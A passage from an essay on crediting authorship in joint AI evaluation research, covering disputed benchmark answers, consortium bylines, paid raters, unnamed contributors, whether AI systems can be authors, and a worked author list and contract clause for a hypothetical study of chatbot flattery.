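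The organisers added expert review to catch such errors, but it missed many. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29 per cent of the official answers to the text-only biology and chemistry questions. The organisers later reviewed those subjects and health, and estimated that about 18 per cent of the answers were disputed. Neither figure shows that anyone cheated. Contributors who wanted the prize or authorship had a stronger reason to find questions that models failed than to make sure the official answers were right. A joint programme could withhold part of the reward until a second expert has solved the question without seeing the answer.

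The government network credited its February 2025 language-testing exercise in two ways. It published the 2025 report under its own name, while the full 2026 paper lists individual staff, beginning with Vij and Chua. An institutional byline shows that the governments stand behind the result. Individual names tell readers whom to contact and help staff who may later apply for research jobs. No dispute over credit in these exercises has become public, possibly because salaried officials have less to gain from an extra publication than students do.

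A consortium can shorten a byline by using a group name and still credit its members individually. ICMJE allows this if the paper identifies which members are authors. MEDLINE, the main index of medical papers, will also list the individual members, but only if a note with the byline states clearly where their names appear and whether they are authors or collaborators. If a consortium omits the note, hundreds of people can be left without a searchable record of their work.

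### Developer staff, paid raters and people without names

An engineer who only opens research accounts has supplied resources, which does not meet ICMJE's first criterion for authorship. But if an engineer explains how the company records a returning user and notices that the researchers have misread the figures, the engineer has helped interpret the data and should be offered authorship.

The flattery contract allows the developer to comment on the report but not to approve it, whereas ICMJE requires every author to approve the final text. If the developer's engineer is an author, the developer could hold up the report by telling the engineer to refuse approval. The partners can avoid this by agreeing that an author who refuses approval leaves the author list, with a note of the contribution, and that the others may then publish. Another problem arises when authors outside the company cannot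 see all the evidence. ICMJE (2026) gave authors' access to data its own section in January.

Whether a rater or translator becomes an author should depend on whether their judgement shaped the study, not on whether they were paid, since professors receive salaries too. Raters in the network's exercises contributed to the method when they spotted an invalid prompt and misreadings by the judge models. Someone who applies a finished scoring guide to 200 replies has done less and may prefer a named acknowledgement. ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from anyone acknowledged, because readers may assume that those people endorse the paper's conclusions.

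Language tests also raise a question of fairness between countries. The ICMJE asks editors to question a paper that has data from a low- or middle-income country but no local authors, and says they may reject it. This would apply to a study of how a chatbot answers in Swahili if Kenyan raters did much of the interpretation but only British and American researchers were listed as authors.

Some contributors, such as a security specialist at a public institute, cannot be named. William Gosset, a statistician at the Guinness brewery, faced a milder version of this problem because the company did not let its staff publish under their own names. He signed a 1908 paper on small samples as "Student", and statisticians still call the method Student's t-test. He kept the credit because colleagues knew who Student was. A pseudonym would not satisfy ICMJE today, because authors must declare financial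 and other interests, and readers cannot check the interests of someone they cannot identify. An institute can instead describe the unnamed person's work and have a named colleague take responsibility for it.

A different rule should apply to crediting an employee who tells the researchers about a failure inside the company. Thanking that person by name could get them fired, so the report should describe such sources only as a group, and only if the group is large enough to conceal their identities.

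### AI systems as authors

AI systems now do part of the work in many studies. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, Abrishami found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Six per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed some contribution by AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

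These figures depend on what authors choose to disclose. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) describes checking every new paper in two fields of mathematics over five days in September for a statement about AI. De Bie also wanted to contact some of the authors and politely remind them of their responsibility to report their methods.

ICMJE does not accept a chatbot as an author, because a chatbot cannot take responsibility for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. People are responsible for anything they submit, and they should not cite an AI system as an author either. They must disclose how they used AI, in the acknowledgements if it helped with the writing and in the methods section if it helped collect or analyse data. In the flattery study, a judge model that scores replies to poems would therefore appear in the methods.

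Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, reaches the same conclusion about AI agents that can carry out research independently, and also rejects the word "scientist" for them. Pennock says the people who use such agents must oversee them carefully, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions about the research afterwards.

In *AI Authorship*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) argues that authorship does not require responsibility. Large collaborations offer some support for this view, since the Higgs paper had 5,154 authors and few of them could have answered for all of it. But each could be questioned about some part, lose a job over misconduct or issue a correction, and an AI system can do none of these in the same sense.

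Companies have credited AI models with papers without waiting for the journals. In August 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function in what it called "Claude's paper". Two of its mathematicians checked the paper and wrote a separate note. In December the company released a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles a decades-old question about linear operators (discussed in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, 2026). Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, but the argument is credited to an internal Claude model.

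Quanta reports that OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company. Unlike a model, a company can answer for its work and be sued over it. However, a corporate signature leaves out the names of the employees who chose the problem and checked the result, so a junior researcher among them has no authorship credit to show the next employer.

*What does generative AI mean for science?*, by Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, reports that in February 2026 a group of physicists who had used ChatGPT 5.2 extensively added an OpenAI employee, Kevin Weil, to their author list "on behalf of" the model. This gives readers a person to question, but it also gives him scientific credit for something a product did, which ICMJE's first criterion would not allow unless he contributed as well.

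The most organised objection to crediting AI systems comes from mathematicians. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) has more than 4,400 signatories and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not to automated systems. One reason is that AI models draw on published work without citing it properly, so a paper credited to a model can hide the people whose ideas it relies on. The declaration therefore asks mathematicians to search for those sources and to disclose when they cannot trace an idea.

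In September, a dispute over credit followed an announcement by OpenAI's mathematicians that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had resolved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Kakaes, in the Quanta newsletter *Transformation*, points to this controversy and to the long research programme that made the proof possible. Naming the agents as authors, or only the mathematicians who directed them, would not have settled the dispute.

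The declaration is right about responsibility, but its rule on credit can also mislead readers. If a model found the main argument and the person who typed the question signs as sole author, that person gets credit for an idea they did not have. A paper avoids misassigning either credit or responsibility if it clearly describes what the model did and names the people who answer for the paper alongside that description.

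Readers need a responsible author more in research on AI behaviour than in mathematics. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt Claude's proof from Anthropic's files, passed it through three separate checking programs, and confirmed that the formal statement matched the original problem. No program can check in this way whether 500 questions are a fair test of flattery, or whether a reply to a poem is too kind, so someone has to defend those judgements. Readers also need to know if the tested chatbot, or a closely related model, helped analyse the results, for the same reason they need to know if an author owns shares in the developer.

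### The author list of the flattery study

Suppose eight people did most of the work on the flattery study. The table shows how they would be credited under ICMJE's criteria and two other rules. The first resembles the rule at ATLAS and lists everyone with at least 20 days of service as an author, in alphabetical order. The second is a strict version of the rule at BIG-bench and lists everyone with at least one accepted test question as an author.

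| Person | Work | Four criteria | 20 days' service | Accepted question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines Zandt, doctoral student, university | Wrote most questions, ran the university's tests, drafted the report; 200 days | First author | Author | Author |
| Ruth Farrow, statistician, institute | Analysed the results, managed the project; 90 days | Author | Author | No |
| Samir Haddad, engineer, institute | Wrote some questions, ran the institute's tests; 80 days | Author | Author | Author |
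| Lucy Amis, paid rater | Rated replies, rewrote the scoring guide; 5 days | Author | No | No |
| Dana Abbott, data engineer, developer | Prepared the usage records and helped interpret them; 25 days | Author | Author | No |
| Tom Okell, professor, university | Proposed and designed the study, obtained the grant, wrote ten questions; 15 days | Last author | No | Author |
| Karl Bruun, engineer, developer | Opened accounts, kept the tested version running; 30 days | Acknowledged | Author | No |
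| Femi Coker, paid rater | Rated replies; 3 days | Acknowledged | No | No |

Under the four criteria, the byline reads: Ines Zandt, Ruth Farrow, Samir Haddad, Lucy Amis, Dana Abbott and Tom Okell. All six reviewed the draft and approved it. The contribution statement might read as follows:

> Conceptualization: Okell, Farrow. Methodology: Okell, Zandt, Farrow, Amis. Software: Zandt, Haddad. Validation: Haddad. Formal analysis: Farrow, Zandt. Investigation: Zandt, Haddad, Amis, Coker. Resources: Abbott, Bruun. Data curation: Abbott, Zandt. Writing – original draft: Zandt, Farrow. Writing – review & editing: all authors. Visualization: Zandt. Supervision: Okell. Project administration: Farrow. Funding acquisition: Okell. Karl Bruun and Femi Coker are not authors and agreed to be named. A security specialist whom the institute cannot name checked that the chatbot could not contact real people,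 and Haddad takes responsibility for that work. We thank the 200 people who donated their conversations. Two AI models scored the replies to poems; the methods section gives their versions, developers and instructions. A coding assistant wrote part of the test software, and Haddad checked it. Abbott works for the developer and owns shares in it. The other authors have no financial ties to it.

Under the service rule, the byline becomes Abbott, Bruun, Farrow, Haddad and Zandt. Zandt, the student who did the most work, moves from first place to last, and Okell, whose idea it was, is left off. Newspapers would cite the study as "Abbott and colleagues", and because Abbott works for the developer, an independent study would look like the company's own. The rule suits a detector that needs thousands of people to keep it running. Here it fairly rewards Bruun's 30 days of maintenance but poorly reflects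 who did the science.

The third rule makes sense only if the partners invite questions from outside. Suppose they accept one question each from 40 psychologists. The paper would then list all 40 among its 43 authors, but not the statistician who calculated the flattery rate. The partners would get more varied questions, but 40 more people would know something about the held-out set, and any of them could leak a question.

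The four criteria suit the study best, because its authors are few enough to read the whole report and defend it. The contract could record the decision in one more clause:

14. Credit: Before testing begins, the partners list the people they expect to be authors, and they review the list before publication. Authors meet ICMJE's four criteria, and the person who contributed most comes first. Anyone who meets the first criterion, including paid raters and the developer's staff, receives the draft and enough time to comment. An author may withdraw, but no author's refusal can stop the report. The partners describe the work of AI systems in the methods and name a person who answers for each part of it.
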